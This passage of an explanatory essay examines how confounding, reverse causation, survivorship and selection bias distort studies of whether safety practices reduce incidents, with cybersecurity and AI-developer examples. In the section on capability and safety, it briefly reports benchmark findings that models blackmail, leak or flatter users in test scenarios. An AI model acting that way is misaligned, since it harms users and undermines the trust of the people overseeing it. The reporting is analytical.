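The calculation is easier to follow with a hundred firms of each kind. After adjustment for the firms' other characteristics, about 15.4 more of the hundred implementing firms had all six basic precautions. The published estimates also imply that about 5.8 fewer of them had an incident. If implementing the directives reduces incidents only by getting firms to take precautions, then those 15.4 extra firms must account for all of the 5.8 missing incidents. The effect of the six precautions is therefore

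−5.8 ÷ 15.4 ≈ −0.38

or 38 percentage points off the chance of an incident. For the riskiest firms (large ones with high revenue that use cloud services and sell online), this takes the estimated probability from 80 per cent to 42 per cent. The same method applied to the number of precautions gives a reduction of 4.7 points for each one. So the sign has reversed in both versions of the analysis.

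| | Plain regression | With the instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each additional precaution | +2.3 points | −4.7 points |
| All six basic precautions | +9.5 points | −38 points |

### How far to trust the instrument

Dividing by 0.154 multiplies the difference between the two groups of firms by about 6.5, along with any error in that difference. If something other than the six precautions accounted for 3 of the 5.8 missing incidents, the estimated benefit of the precautions would fall from 38 points to about 18.

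The firms themselves declared that they had implemented the directives, and the guidance document is more than 140 pages long. Gandal and colleagues treat a "yes" as a sign that a firm is vigilant, not that it followed every instruction, and argue that vigilance affects incidents only through the precautions the firm takes. This seems doubtful, because a vigilant firm probably also configures its firewall properly and reads its alerts promptly, which yes-or-no questions won't capture. Any such habits would make the precautions look more effective than they are.

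They offer some evidence that timing matters. Among firms with all six basic precautions, 47 per cent of those that had implemented the directives reported an incident, compared with 65 per cent of those that hadn't. Their explanation is that many firms in the second group added their precautions after being attacked. But the same gap could appear if firms that implemented the directives were more vigilant, and vigilance helped in other ways. Among firms without all six precautions, the gap was only 3 points (38 per cent against 41). A general benefit of vigilance would probably have shown up in these firms too, so the smaller gap favours the timing explanation, although vigilance might matter most in firms that have good precautions to work with.

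Another flaw, which Gandal and colleagues acknowledge, is that some firms may have implemented the directives because of an attack. They calculate that this would make the precautions look less effective than they are, so they call their estimate conservative. That is fair for this flaw, but general vigilance biases the estimate the other way, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The estimates are also too imprecise to justify Gandal and colleagues' claim that their evidence is robust. The estimate for the six precautions has a standard error of 22 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. If the precautions did nothing, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in eleven (p = 0.09).

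The 38-point reduction also cannot apply to every firm. The model subtracts the same amount from every firm's chance of an incident. For a firm with none of the measured risk factors, that chance is about 26 per cent without the full set of precautions, so it would be minus 12 per cent with them. The size of the effect also depends on choices in the analysis. An earlier draft, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), used a set of four precautions, a different statistical model and a different example of a large firm, and reported a fall from 69 per cent to 21 per cent.

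The survey's "incidents" included attempted attacks that a firm had to handle as well as successful ones. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm. Most incidents were near misses at worst, so the study provides little evidence about whether the precautions prevent damage. Firms with poor security may also fail to notice attempts, and this detection bias would make precautions look less useful.

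Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual precautions, so a regulator can't use their study to choose between two-factor authentication and encryption. Their design couldn't support such conclusions, because a single instrument can identify the effect of only one variable at a time. Here that variable is either the number of precautions or the set of six.

The main finding that holds up after all this is that the estimate changed sign. A regression on good data, with a high response rate and sensible adjustments for size and industry, gave a clear result in one direction, and a plausible correction for timing reversed it. The same could happen to a similar regression on AI companies.

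### Which comes first, injuries or a good safety climate?

Workplace safety researchers have checked the order of events more directly. They often measure an organisation's safety climate, meaning how its employees perceive its safety policies, procedures and practices. Workplaces with a better climate have fewer injuries, and many researchers have treated this as evidence that a better climate prevents injuries.

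In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) collected 53 results of this kind and sorted them by whether the injuries came before or after the climate survey. In 42 of them, the injuries came first. Most of the researchers involved still treated the injuries as the outcome, even though a later survey can't have prevented them. It's at least as likely that the injuries changed what employees thought of their employer's safety policies.

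Beus and colleagues could compare the two directions for studies of whole work groups. Past injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with safety climate, and climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, so injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries. Beus and colleagues call the difference "very small", and with only 10 and 11 results for the two directions, it could easily be chance. One part of safety climate, employees' view of how committed managers are to safety, was more strongly correlated with later injuries (−0.30) than with earlier ones (−0.22).

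These figures often fit the view that both directions matter better than the view that only one does. But two similar correlations could also arise with no causation in either direction. For example, a quarry with unstable rock may injure people every year and get poor safety ratings from its employees every year. Its poor safety climate would correlate with both last year's injuries and next year's, even if neither climate nor injuries affected the other. Beus and colleagues found signs of this problem in the surveys. Some included questions about how dangerous the employees' job was, which isn't a safety practice, and surveys with more off-topic questions of this sort correlated more strongly with past injuries.

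### Hospitals that invested before or after a breach

When the data include dates, researchers can separate organisations that acted early from those that reacted. Kwon and Johnson (2014) did this for data breaches at American hospitals in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*. The study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's Vanderbilt University summary, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* Kwon and Johnson classed a security investment as proactive if the hospital made it before a breach and reactive if it came afterwards, then modelled hospitals' breach rates.

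In a version of the analysis that measures investments by their estimated cost, each additional unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4 per cent lower breach rate, while reactive investment was associated with practically no difference. This seems to support acting early, but the contrast between the two estimates is less certain than it looks because each has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points.

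The contrast also has two possible explanations. Hospitals that invest after a breach may buy the wrong things because they are preparing for a repeat of the last attack. Or reactive investment may work just as well, but the hospitals that make it may be in more danger to begin with, since all of them have already been breached. Kwon and Johnson correct statistically for self-selection, but this helps only as far as the correction captures the reasons why some hospitals are easier or more attractive to attack.

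Their results on regulation raise the same doubt. The benefit was 4 per cent where no law pressed hospitals to invest, but the estimates imply only about 1 per cent where there was such a law. Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investments do more good than compulsory ones. They may be right, since a hospital that is only trying to satisfy a rule may not think hard about its own weaknesses. But the same pattern would appear if well-run hospitals volunteer early and have fewer breaches because they are well run. A regulator would want to know which explanation is correct, because requiring every hospital to buy the tools wouldn't make them all well run.

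A later study of the same industry, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), didn't find the general benefit. Across more than 5,000 hospitals, which had 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, having more security technology did not in itself reduce breaches. It helped only hospitals that had built security into their routines, and even there it took time. Angst and colleagues couldn't observe which hospitals had done this. They used a model to infer it, partly from how each hospital's risk of a breach had changed over time, so the finding that these hospitals benefited isn't fully independent of how they were identified.

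### Parental controls on ChatGPT

AI developers react to harm too. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had played a part in his death. On 2 September the company published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which promised parental controls within the next month. It released them on 29 September, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025). The controls let parents link their account to their child's and set hours when the child can't use the chatbot.

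Suppose somebody had compiled a table of AI companies on 1 October 2025, with one column for parental controls and another for lawsuits over harm to teenagers. OpenAI would have had a "yes" in both. A small developer that sells a coding tool to businesses would have had a "no" in both. With enough rows like these, the table would show that companies with parental controls get sued more often over harm to teenagers, and a careless reader might decide that the controls don't work. In fact the table would contain no evidence about them either way, because nobody could have used them when the harm occurred. (ChatGPT also had over 700 million users, which would have produced more lawsuits whatever the company did.)

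A more careful table would count only the harms that happened after 29 September. Even then, the dates wouldn't fully explain why OpenAI acted. OpenAI wrote on 2 September that its work on how its models respond to distress was "already" underway. The lawsuit may have prompted the controls, sped them up, or merely preceded them. The public usually knows when a company announced a safeguard but not when it decided on it.

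### What dates can and can't settle

Dates can rule out some explanations. If a company introduced monitoring in June, the monitoring neither caused nor failed to prevent an incident in March. A researcher who knows when each company adopted a practice can group companies by what they were doing before the incidents happened, as in the January rows of the table of 1,000 companies. This removes the crudest form of reverse causation.

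Comparing a company's incidents before and after it adopts a practice doesn't remove the effect of luck on who adopts. Suppose a company averages 10 incidents a year, has an unlucky year with 16, and brings in outside testing as a result. The next year it has 10 again, a fall of 38 per cent that would have happened without the testing. Difference-in-differences can produce the same error. If the comparison companies had 10 incidents in both years, the estimate would be that testing prevented 6. Several years of data from before the adoption would show that 16 was unusual. A comparison with companies that had an equally bad year and changed nothing would be better still.

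Companies also act on dangers they expect. For example, a developer that follows its safety framework will tighten its security before it releases a more dangerous model. If incidents then increase, the timing could suggest that the tighter security caused the increase, even though the new model did. To interpret that sequence, a researcher would need to know why the developer tightened its security when it did and what it expected to happen otherwise.

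## Is it the practice, or the size and competence of the organisation that adopts it?

Even when a company adopted a practice long before any incident, it may differ from its rivals in other ways that affect its record. Size is the most obvious difference. Large companies may have more incidents because more people use their products, and they may also be more likely to have adopted a practice such as outside testing.

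| | Companies with the practice | Incidents at each | Companies without it | Incidents at each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 8 | 15 | 2 | 20 |
| Small | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| All | 10 | 12.6 (average) | 10 | 7.2 (average) |

The practice cuts incidents by 25 per cent at both large companies (from 20 to 15) and small ones (from 4 to 3). But eight of the ten adopters are large, so adopters average (8 × 15 + 2 × 3) ÷ 10 = 12.6 incidents. Only two of the ten other companies are large, so they average (2 × 20 + 8 × 4) ÷ 10 = 7.2. A researcher who ignored size would report that companies with the practice have 75 per cent more incidents. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

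Without the practice, the adopters would have averaged 16.8 incidents, 9.6 more than the non-adopters. This difference is entirely due to size, since eight of the ten adopters are large, compared with two of the ten non-adopters. The practice lowered the adopters' average by 4.2, which leaves the observed gap of 5.4.

The remedy is to compare large companies with large ones and small with small, and then combine the results. If all twenty companies had the practice, they would average 9 incidents, and if none did, they would average 12, which gives the correct 25 per cent reduction. Regression makes much the same adjustment for many variables at once. Both methods need companies of each size with and without the practice. If all ten large companies had adopted it, there would be no data on how large companies fare without it, and a regression would fill the gap by extrapolating from the small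 ones.

### Size and security at 1,259 web hosts

Web hosting is an example of how much size can matter. In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017) studied 1,259 companies that host many customers' websites on shared servers. For each host, they counted the sites that criminals used in the second half of 2016 for phishing (fake pages that steal passwords) or for spreading malicious software. Two measures of size, the number of websites and the number of internet addresses they share, explained 71 per cent of the variation in each kind of abuse. By their estimates, a host ten times as large on both measures had about nine times as much phishing.

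They also scanned a sample of each host's websites for 15 signs of good or bad security, such as whether the software was up to date, and condensed these into four scores. Adding the four scores to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 71 to 74 per cent for malicious software and to 76 per cent for phishing.

Security still matters. Among hosts of the same size, the model predicts that the worst tenth on one of the scores, web application security, have more than four times as much phishing as the best tenth. Size will account for most of the variation in abuse however well a practice works, because the median host had about 10,000 websites and the largest had 33 million. The share of variation explained describes why hosts' totals differ, but a host deciding whether to update its software needs to know how much its own total would change.

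The fourfold difference may still be an overestimate. The scoring treats a website with no content management system (software such as WordPress for building and editing sites) as more secure than one with an up-to-date system. A host whose customers mostly have simple pages therefore scores well even if it does nothing to secure them.

In an early version of their analysis, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found that hosts with more outdated content management systems had more phishing. When they also accounted for the total number of such systems, outdated or not, the relationship reversed. Hosts with many outdated systems usually have many systems, and the total number was associated with more phishing. The reversal is not a reason to stop updating software. They took it as a warning against reading any single indicator as a cause, and from then on treated the indicators as signs of how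 much effort goes into security overall. That makes their results more believable, but less useful to a host that wants to know which practice to copy.

### Two studies of open-source software with opposite answers

Programmers build much of their software from packages, code that other people have published for reuse. An automated tool called the OpenSSF Scorecard checks a package's public code repository for security practices, such as having a second person review each change, and combines the results into a maturity score from 0 to 10.

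Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, found that each additional point on a package's security-practice score was associated with 0.5 more vulnerabilities, though they had expected fewer. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, found that higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities, but their study differed from the earlier one in nearly every way.

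| | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packages | 2,422, in JavaScript and Python | 146,951, in JavaScript |
| Which ones | Only packages with a reported vulnerability | Also packages with none |
| Vulnerabilities counted | All ever reported in the package itself | Those still open, including in other packages it relies on |
| Adjusted for | Nothing | Age, size, contributors, downloads and number of dependencies |

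Popularity may well explain part of the difference between the two results, since the second study corrected for it. Zahan and colleagues suggested this explanation for their own result in 2022, because their packages averaged 72 million downloads and heavily used code gets more scrutiny. But the two studies also counted different things, which could have reversed the result even without the controls. A well-maintained project finds and fixes many vulnerabilities, so it has a long history of reported ones and few that are still open. Both results could therefore be true of the same packages.

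The 2025 result is also partly circular. One of the Scorecard's checks is whether the project has open vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams appear to have left it in the overall score that they used to predict open vulnerabilities. Ten checks return a result for nearly every package. If only those ten count, then under the tool's published weights a package with ten or more open vulnerabilities scores about 1.3 points lower than an otherwise identical package with none. That is a large difference, since 90 per cent of the packages score 3.6 or less. The AI Safety Index has the same problem, because its grades already reflect incidents.

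Comparisons of individual practices avoid this circularity. For each practice, Zahan and Williams compared packages that differed in the practice but were similar on the five control variables. Active maintenance and protection of the main code branch were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities, but code review was associated with more. Zahan and Williams think this is because reviewers find more vulnerabilities, which is plausible. But projects with more contributors also review more code, and they may differ in ways that the matching didn't remove.

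The results for speed of repair are a further reason for caution, because they depended on the method. Packages with higher scores replaced vulnerable dependencies sooner in the regression but took about 75 days longer in the matched comparison, even though both analyses adjusted for the same five characteristics.

### Well-run companies

Well-run companies tend to adopt recommended practices early and would probably have few incidents even without them. The vigilant firms in Gandal and colleagues' Israeli study posed this problem. Competence is harder to control for than size because no dataset records it.

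A practice sometimes appears to have an effect it can't have, which suggests that the organisation's general competence may be responsible. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies of whether security measures reduce harm in real organisations. One of them, an industry report on ransomware, found that 69 per cent of affected organisations with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone app) paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. But multi-factor authentication can't restore an organisation's files after a break-in. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations that use it are more mature in general and therefore better at recovering. The same report found no significant difference in payment between organisations with and without backups, even though backups are meant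 to restore lost files.

Researchers can check whether a practice appears to improve an outcome that it couldn't affect. If AI developers that use outside testers also had fewer payroll errors, that would suggest that good management explains at least some of their better safety records.

Estimates of how well multi-factor authentication works also depend heavily on what researchers compare. In a study of Microsoft accounts, it cut the risk of account takeover by 99 per cent. The insurance broker Marsh compared companies' answers to a questionnaire with their insurance claims, and multi-factor authentication ranked last of eleven controls. Companies without it were 1.44 times as likely to make a claim as companies with it.

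Woods and Seymour offer several explanations, including patchy implementation and the possibility that Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers. Patchy implementation alone could have a large effect. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1 per cent chance of being taken over in a year, and it protects 950 of them with a measure that stops 99 per cent of takeovers. Expected takeovers fall from 10 a year to about 0.6, but the chance of at least one falls only from nearly 100 per cent to about 45 per cent, mostly because of the 50 unprotected accounts. A filter on an AI system could likewise block 99 per cent of harmful requests and still leave a large deployer almost certain to have an incident.

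### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims have some advantages over other incident counts. A claim involves an actual loss, and the company has a financial reason to report it. Insurers also hold data on companies' security that academics can't easily get.

But the comparisons are mostly crude. Marsh tested one control at a time, without adjusting for size, industry or the other ten controls. "Hardening", which means removing or locking down features that an attacker could use, had the highest ratio (5.58), followed by tight control of administrators' accounts (2.92) and monitoring of staff computers and other devices (2.23). Staff training (1.76) and email filtering (1.56) had slightly higher ratios than multi-factor authentication. If each ratio were a separate causal effect, a company with all six controls would be about 144 times less likely to make a claim than a company with none,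 which is hard to believe. The controls may partly prevent the same incidents, or all six ratios may reflect the same good management.

Size and attractiveness to attackers matter in insurance claims data too. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue predicted claims better than anything else it measured. Financial firms invest in the best controls but still suffer many attacks, because criminals target firms with money. The insurer At-Bay reported claims from 0.19 per cent of companies that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers, 0.14 per cent of those that used Microsoft's cloud service and 0.07 per cent of those that used Google's. Google's service may well be safer, but the companies that use it may also be younger, smaller or easier to defend.

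Woods and Seymour found the most consistent support for hardening and for installing security updates quickly. They concluded that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one, and that the evidence doesn't support making specific controls compulsory. Fast updates could also be mainly a sign of a competent IT department. But the mechanism is well understood, since an update closes a hole that attackers are known to use. Woods and Seymour argue that correlations backed by such technical knowledge are a reasonable basis for action. That seems right, and it means a similar correlation should count for less when nobody can explain how the practice would prevent harm.

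### What should AI incidents be divided by?

Dividing incidents by exposure is the simplest correction for size, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the choice of exposure is part of the question, not a correction to make afterwards. Here are two invented developers, one that mainly sells a chatbot and one that mainly sells agents:

| | Chatbot developer | Agent developer |
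| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | 200 | 100 |
| Users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Sessions | 2 billion | 500 million |
| Hours of work by agents | 20 million | 100 million |
| Incidents per million users | 2 | 10 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Incidents per million agent hours | 10 | 1 |

The chatbot developer looks five times safer per user and ten times more dangerous per agent hour. Both figures are correct, but they suit different kinds of harm. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops in a person over months, so it makes sense to count it per user. Harmful answers are better counted per session. For agents that delete files or send money to the wrong place, agent hours are a better denominator, and the numerator should include only incidents that agents caused.

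Outsiders rarely have any of these figures, so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses substitutes. For automated vehicles, it uses the miles that companies report to California's vehicle regulator, which is about as good as exposure data gets. For deepfakes, it estimates how many people have the tools from the number of stars (a kind of public bookmark) that open-source projects have on the website GitHub. But starring a project takes almost no effort, and one person with the software can make thousands of images.

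Trout and colleagues found that AI use is rising substantially faster than recorded incidents, and this held when they varied their assumptions. But consumer products dominate their usage index, while their main concern is businesses and agents. If harmless chats are growing fastest, incidents per unit of use could fall even while agents become more dangerous.

Uses also differ in how much harm a failure can do. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from a decision into three factors:

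expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure leads to harm × average severity of the harm

The middle factor depends on how automated the system is. Their illustration assumes that a failure leads to harm 90 per cent of the time in a highly automated system and 15 per cent of the time under closer human oversight. Two deployers could therefore use the same model for the same number of equally important decisions, and one would have six times as many incidents as the other. A researcher who wants to know whether testing the model helps should compare deployers with similar levels of automation. But adjusting for automation would be a mistake if the question is whether human approval helps, because requiring human approval means automating less.

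Adjusting for exposure can mislead in a similar way when a practice works by reducing exposure. Suppose a developer stops its chatbot from giving medical advice, and incidents and sessions both fall by 10 per cent. The number of incidents per session hasn't changed, although fewer people have come to harm.

Dividing incidents by exposure does not fully correct for size either, unless incidents grow in proportion to exposure. Suppose the large companies in the table of twenty have 10 million users each and the small ones have 4 million. Adopters then have 1.43 incidents per million users and non-adopters have 1.38, so a practice that prevents a quarter of incidents looks slightly harmful. In this example, large companies have twice the underlying incident rate per user of small ones, perhaps because they attract more determined attackers.

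### Are safer models just more capable models?

AI developers also differ in how capable their models are. A developer with a very capable model may have more money for safety work, and the model's capability can itself raise or lower the number of incidents. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes when someone asks about a medicine, but it may also be more useful to a hacker.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that more capable language models scored higher on some safety tests. They combined each model's results on 12 capability tests into one score, then correlated that score with safety test results across several dozen models. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68. A developer could therefore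 have improved its scores on these two safety tests just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues called presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". More capable models did worse at avoiding sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, with a correlation of −0.67.

Those models are now old, and later tests of model behaviour have given mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate a computer plan long tasks safely, more capable models did better. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. This shrank to −0.16 when the sample was expanded to 40, but chance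 could explain the change.

Comparing models from the same developer is a useful check because the company's general competence and many of its practices stay roughly the same. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores models on scenarios about human rights. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than its Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower, so greater capability doesn't automatically mean greater safety, at least on this test.

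There is no standard correction for capability, so researchers will have to measure its relationship with each outcome they study. Wang and colleagues adjusted for it using two knowledge tests and still found differences between developers. Among models of similar capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in rankings on blackmail and leaks, and for more than half on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). You would expect such differences if developers' practices matter, but Wang and colleagues don't claim a causal effect, since each developer contributed only a few models and knowledge tests may miss other kinds of ability. The differences also don't show which practice, if any, produced them.

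### How much can adjustment do?

A researcher who adjusts for every available variable can hide a practice's real benefit, because some of those variables may be consequences of the practice. Suppose live monitoring works by driving abusers away. Heavy abuse affects 20 per cent of deployers with monitoring and 60 per cent of those without it. Deployers with heavy abuse average 10 incidents and the rest average 2, whether or not they have monitoring. The monitored deployers then average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 incidents, and the others average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so monitoring has nearly halved the number of incidents. But if the researcher compares only deployers with the same level of abuse, monitoring seems to have no effect, because deployers with and without it both average 10 incidents when abuse is heavy and 2 when it is not.

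Some of the variables that researchers routinely control for may be partly results of the practice. Zahan and Williams adjusted for downloads, but programmers may download a package because it has good security practices. A company known for safety may likewise win more customers. Measuring size and popularity before the practice began avoids most of this problem, though it requires records from several years.

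Then there are the confounders that nobody measured. Zahan and Williams list organisational resources, developers' expertise and security culture among the things their matching couldn't take into account. Researchers can't adjust for these, but they can calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain a result completely. Epidemiologists use a number called the E-value for this. If R is the risk without the practice divided by the risk with it, then

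E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For a practice that appears to halve the risk, R is 2 and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To fully explain this result, an unmeasured confounder would need a risk ratio of at least about 3.4 with both adoption and incidents, after adjusting for the measured confounders. If its link with one were weaker, its link with the other would have to be stronger.

Suppose, for example, that the practice is useless and the hidden factor is bad management. All the companies without the practice are badly run, compared with 29.3 per cent of those with it, so bad management is 3.4 times as common among non-adopters. Badly run companies have a 34.1 per cent chance of an incident, also 3.4 times the 10 per cent chance for well-run ones. The non-adopters' risk is then 34.1 per cent, and the adopters' risk is 0.293 × 34.1 + 0.707 × 10, or about 17.1 per cent, so the practice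 appears to halve the risk even though it has no effect.

The same formula gives 2.2 for Marsh's result on multi-factor authentication and 10.6 for its result on hardening. A single confounder of strength 10.6 seems unlikely, but several moderate ones can add up to a strong one, and Marsh adjusted for no confounders. Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. If the risk appears to halve but the data are also compatible with a 10 per cent reduction, a confounder of strength 1.5 would be enough to make the interval include no effect. The E-value covers only confounding, so a result with a high E-value can still come from reverse causation or uneven detection.

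Whether 3.4 is a demanding requirement depends on what else is known about the organisations. Among the twenty companies at the start, large companies were four times as common among adopters as among non-adopters, and being large multiplied incidents by five. An equally strong hidden factor working in the opposite direction could make a useless practice appear to prevent more than half of all incidents.

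## Are the organisations compared numerous and representative enough?

Adjusting for size or competence corrects only for differences among the organisations in the data. Others are missing, often because of how safe or successful they were, and those that remain may be too few to show which practices work.

### Failed companies drop out of view

When companies learn from other companies, they mostly observe survivors, as the management researcher Jerker Denrell pointed out in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). He showed that a risky practice can look beneficial among survivors even if it made no difference on average to the companies that tried it, because risky companies tend to do either very well or very badly, and the ones that do very badly disappear.

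In an invented version with AI start-ups, skipping outside testing is harmful on average. Half of the start-ups that skip it happen to have a safe product, and the other half release one with a serious flaw. Any start-up with more than ten incidents in a year closes.

| | Outside testing | No outside testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-ups | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents at each | 4 | 1 at half of them, 11 at the rest |
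| Average for all start-ups | 4 | 6 |
| Start-ups that survive | 100 | 50 |
| Average for survivors | 4 | 1 |

Skipping the tests raises the average number of incidents by half. But a researcher who collects data after the closures will find that the surviving start-ups without testing had only a quarter as many incidents as those with it.

Unsuccessful companies can also drop out of view by changing their approach, as Denrell points out in an article by Krakovsky (2004) for Stanford's business school. If the 50 unlucky start-ups had brought in outside testing instead of closing, their past incidents would have counted towards the average for start-ups with testing. That average would then be 6.3 incidents, while the average for start-ups without testing would still be 1.

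Studying only the best performers can make this worse. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, shows that as selection gets harsher, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall. The table shows a similar pattern. Half of all the start-ups use outside testing, as do two-thirds of the survivors, but none of the 50 start-ups with the best record, one incident each, uses it.

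### Organisations chosen for their good records

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few disasters. They looked at flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. These "high reliability organisations" seemed to share several traits. They trained staff continuously, had backups for critical systems, and let whoever had the most expertise make decisions in an emergency. Other industries, including healthcare, have since taken up the idea.

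The Berkeley group never intended to draw a large sample. Bourrier (2011) writes in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that whether an organisation counted as highly reliable was "decided upfront". Karlene Roberts acknowledges in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that most research in the field she helped to found "still selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers choose organisations by the outcome they want to explain.

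Without unreliable organisations for comparison, nobody can tell whether the traits common to reliable organisations matter, because organisations that have accidents may have them too. One such trait is the use of backups and other added protections. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a reactor in Michigan that partly melted in 1966 after a piece of metal, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and stopped the flow of coolant.

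Dulac and colleagues also suggest that the records may be good because the work is easier to do safely, whatever the training or culture. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay flights when the weather is bad.

Dulac and colleagues question how good the safety records of "high-reliability" organisations are. One definition counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't. Many dangerous operations could fail at any second, which gives them tens of thousands of chances a day, so an organisation could have a fatal accident every day and still qualify. They argue for comparing accident rates per activity instead, and say that the rate for aircraft carrier landings is relatively high.

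A good record in one part of an organisation may also be weak evidence about the rest. Diablo Canyon's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, later had a gas pipeline explode in San Bruno, California, which Roberts lists among recent failures of reliability. The Berkeley group hadn't studied the pipelines, so the explosion doesn't refute its findings. But it would be a mistake to copy the whole company just because its nuclear plant ran well.

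The Berkeley group wasn't trying to make recommendations. Its cases are better suited to showing whether an organisation can run a hazardous operation for years without a disaster. One clear example is enough to show that this is possible, but finding out which practices made it possible requires a comparison with less successful organisations.

### The 97 per cent without access controls

Choosing organisations for their bad records causes the same problem. IBM (2025) announced that 97 per cent of organisations with a breach of their AI models or applications lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who can use an AI system and what it can reach. The figure comes from IBM's annual study of data breaches, which covered 600 organisations that had all suffered a breach of some kind between March 2024 and February 2025. Thirteen per cent, or about 78, said the breach involved AI, and about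 76 of those lacked the controls. IBM concluded that ungoverned systems are "more likely to be breached".

That conclusion also requires knowing what share of organisations without an AI breach lacked the controls, which IBM's announcement doesn't give. To see how much this share matters, suppose that 100 of 10,000 organisations had an AI breach and that, as in IBM's study, 97 of those 100 lacked access controls.

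| Share of the other 9,900 that lacked controls | Risk of a breach without controls | Risk of a breach with controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.15% |
| 97% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

IBM found that 97 per cent of organisations with a breach lacked controls, but whether controls were associated with lower risk depends on how many organisations without a breach also lacked them. If 80 per cent did, organisations without controls were eight times as likely to have a breach. If 97 per cent did, the controls made no visible difference. If 99 per cent did, organisations with controls had almost three times the risk.

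Other figures from IBM suggest that such controls may be rare everywhere. Of the 600 organisations, 63 per cent had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Only about one in eight had a policy and checked regularly for unauthorised AI. Some organisations may also have decided their controls weren't "proper" because somebody had got past them.

Epidemiologists often recruit people who have a disease and similar people who don't, then ask both groups about their past. Researchers could likewise find organisations that resemble the 78 but had no AI breach, and ask which controls they had over the same period. The rest of IBM's sample would be an imperfect comparison group, because those organisations all had some other breach.

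IBM's cost figures come from the same sample. Breaches cost $1.9 million less on average at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work. This may reflect a real benefit, but average costs can mislead when the data leave out breaches that were prevented. Suppose a group of companies would have had 80 breaches costing $1 million each and 20 costing $10 million each, and a practice prevents 72 of the small ones and 10 of the large ones. Total losses fall from $280 million to $108 million, but the average cost of a breach rises from $2.8 million to $6 million. A survey of breached companies would therefore make the practice appear to increase costs.

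### How companies get into the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute selects companies for the AI Safety Index mainly by how capable their models are on a public leaderboard. It also aims to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it can keep a company from the previous edition. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

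Selecting companies by capability is sensible if the aim is to describe the leading developers. It is a problem when looking for causes, because it can create a link between safety effort and other traits among the selected companies that doesn't exist among developers in general.

Suppose there are 400 developers, and safety effort has no effect on incidents. Rich developers have 2 incidents a year and poor ones have 6, perhaps because they can't afford enough engineers. Money makes a developer's models more capable, while safety work makes them less capable because it uses staff and computing power that could have gone into training. A developer is capable enough for the list if it is rich or neglects safety.

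| | Developers | Incidents at each | On the list? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich, high safety effort | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| Rich, low safety effort | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| Poor, low safety effort | 100 | 6 | Yes |
| Poor, high safety effort | 100 | 6 | No |

Among all 400 developers, those with high and low safety effort both average 4 incidents. Among those on the list, developers with high effort average 2 and those with low effort average 4. Safety effort seems to halve incidents only because every poor developer that made the list did so by neglecting safety, a selection effect that statisticians call collider bias.

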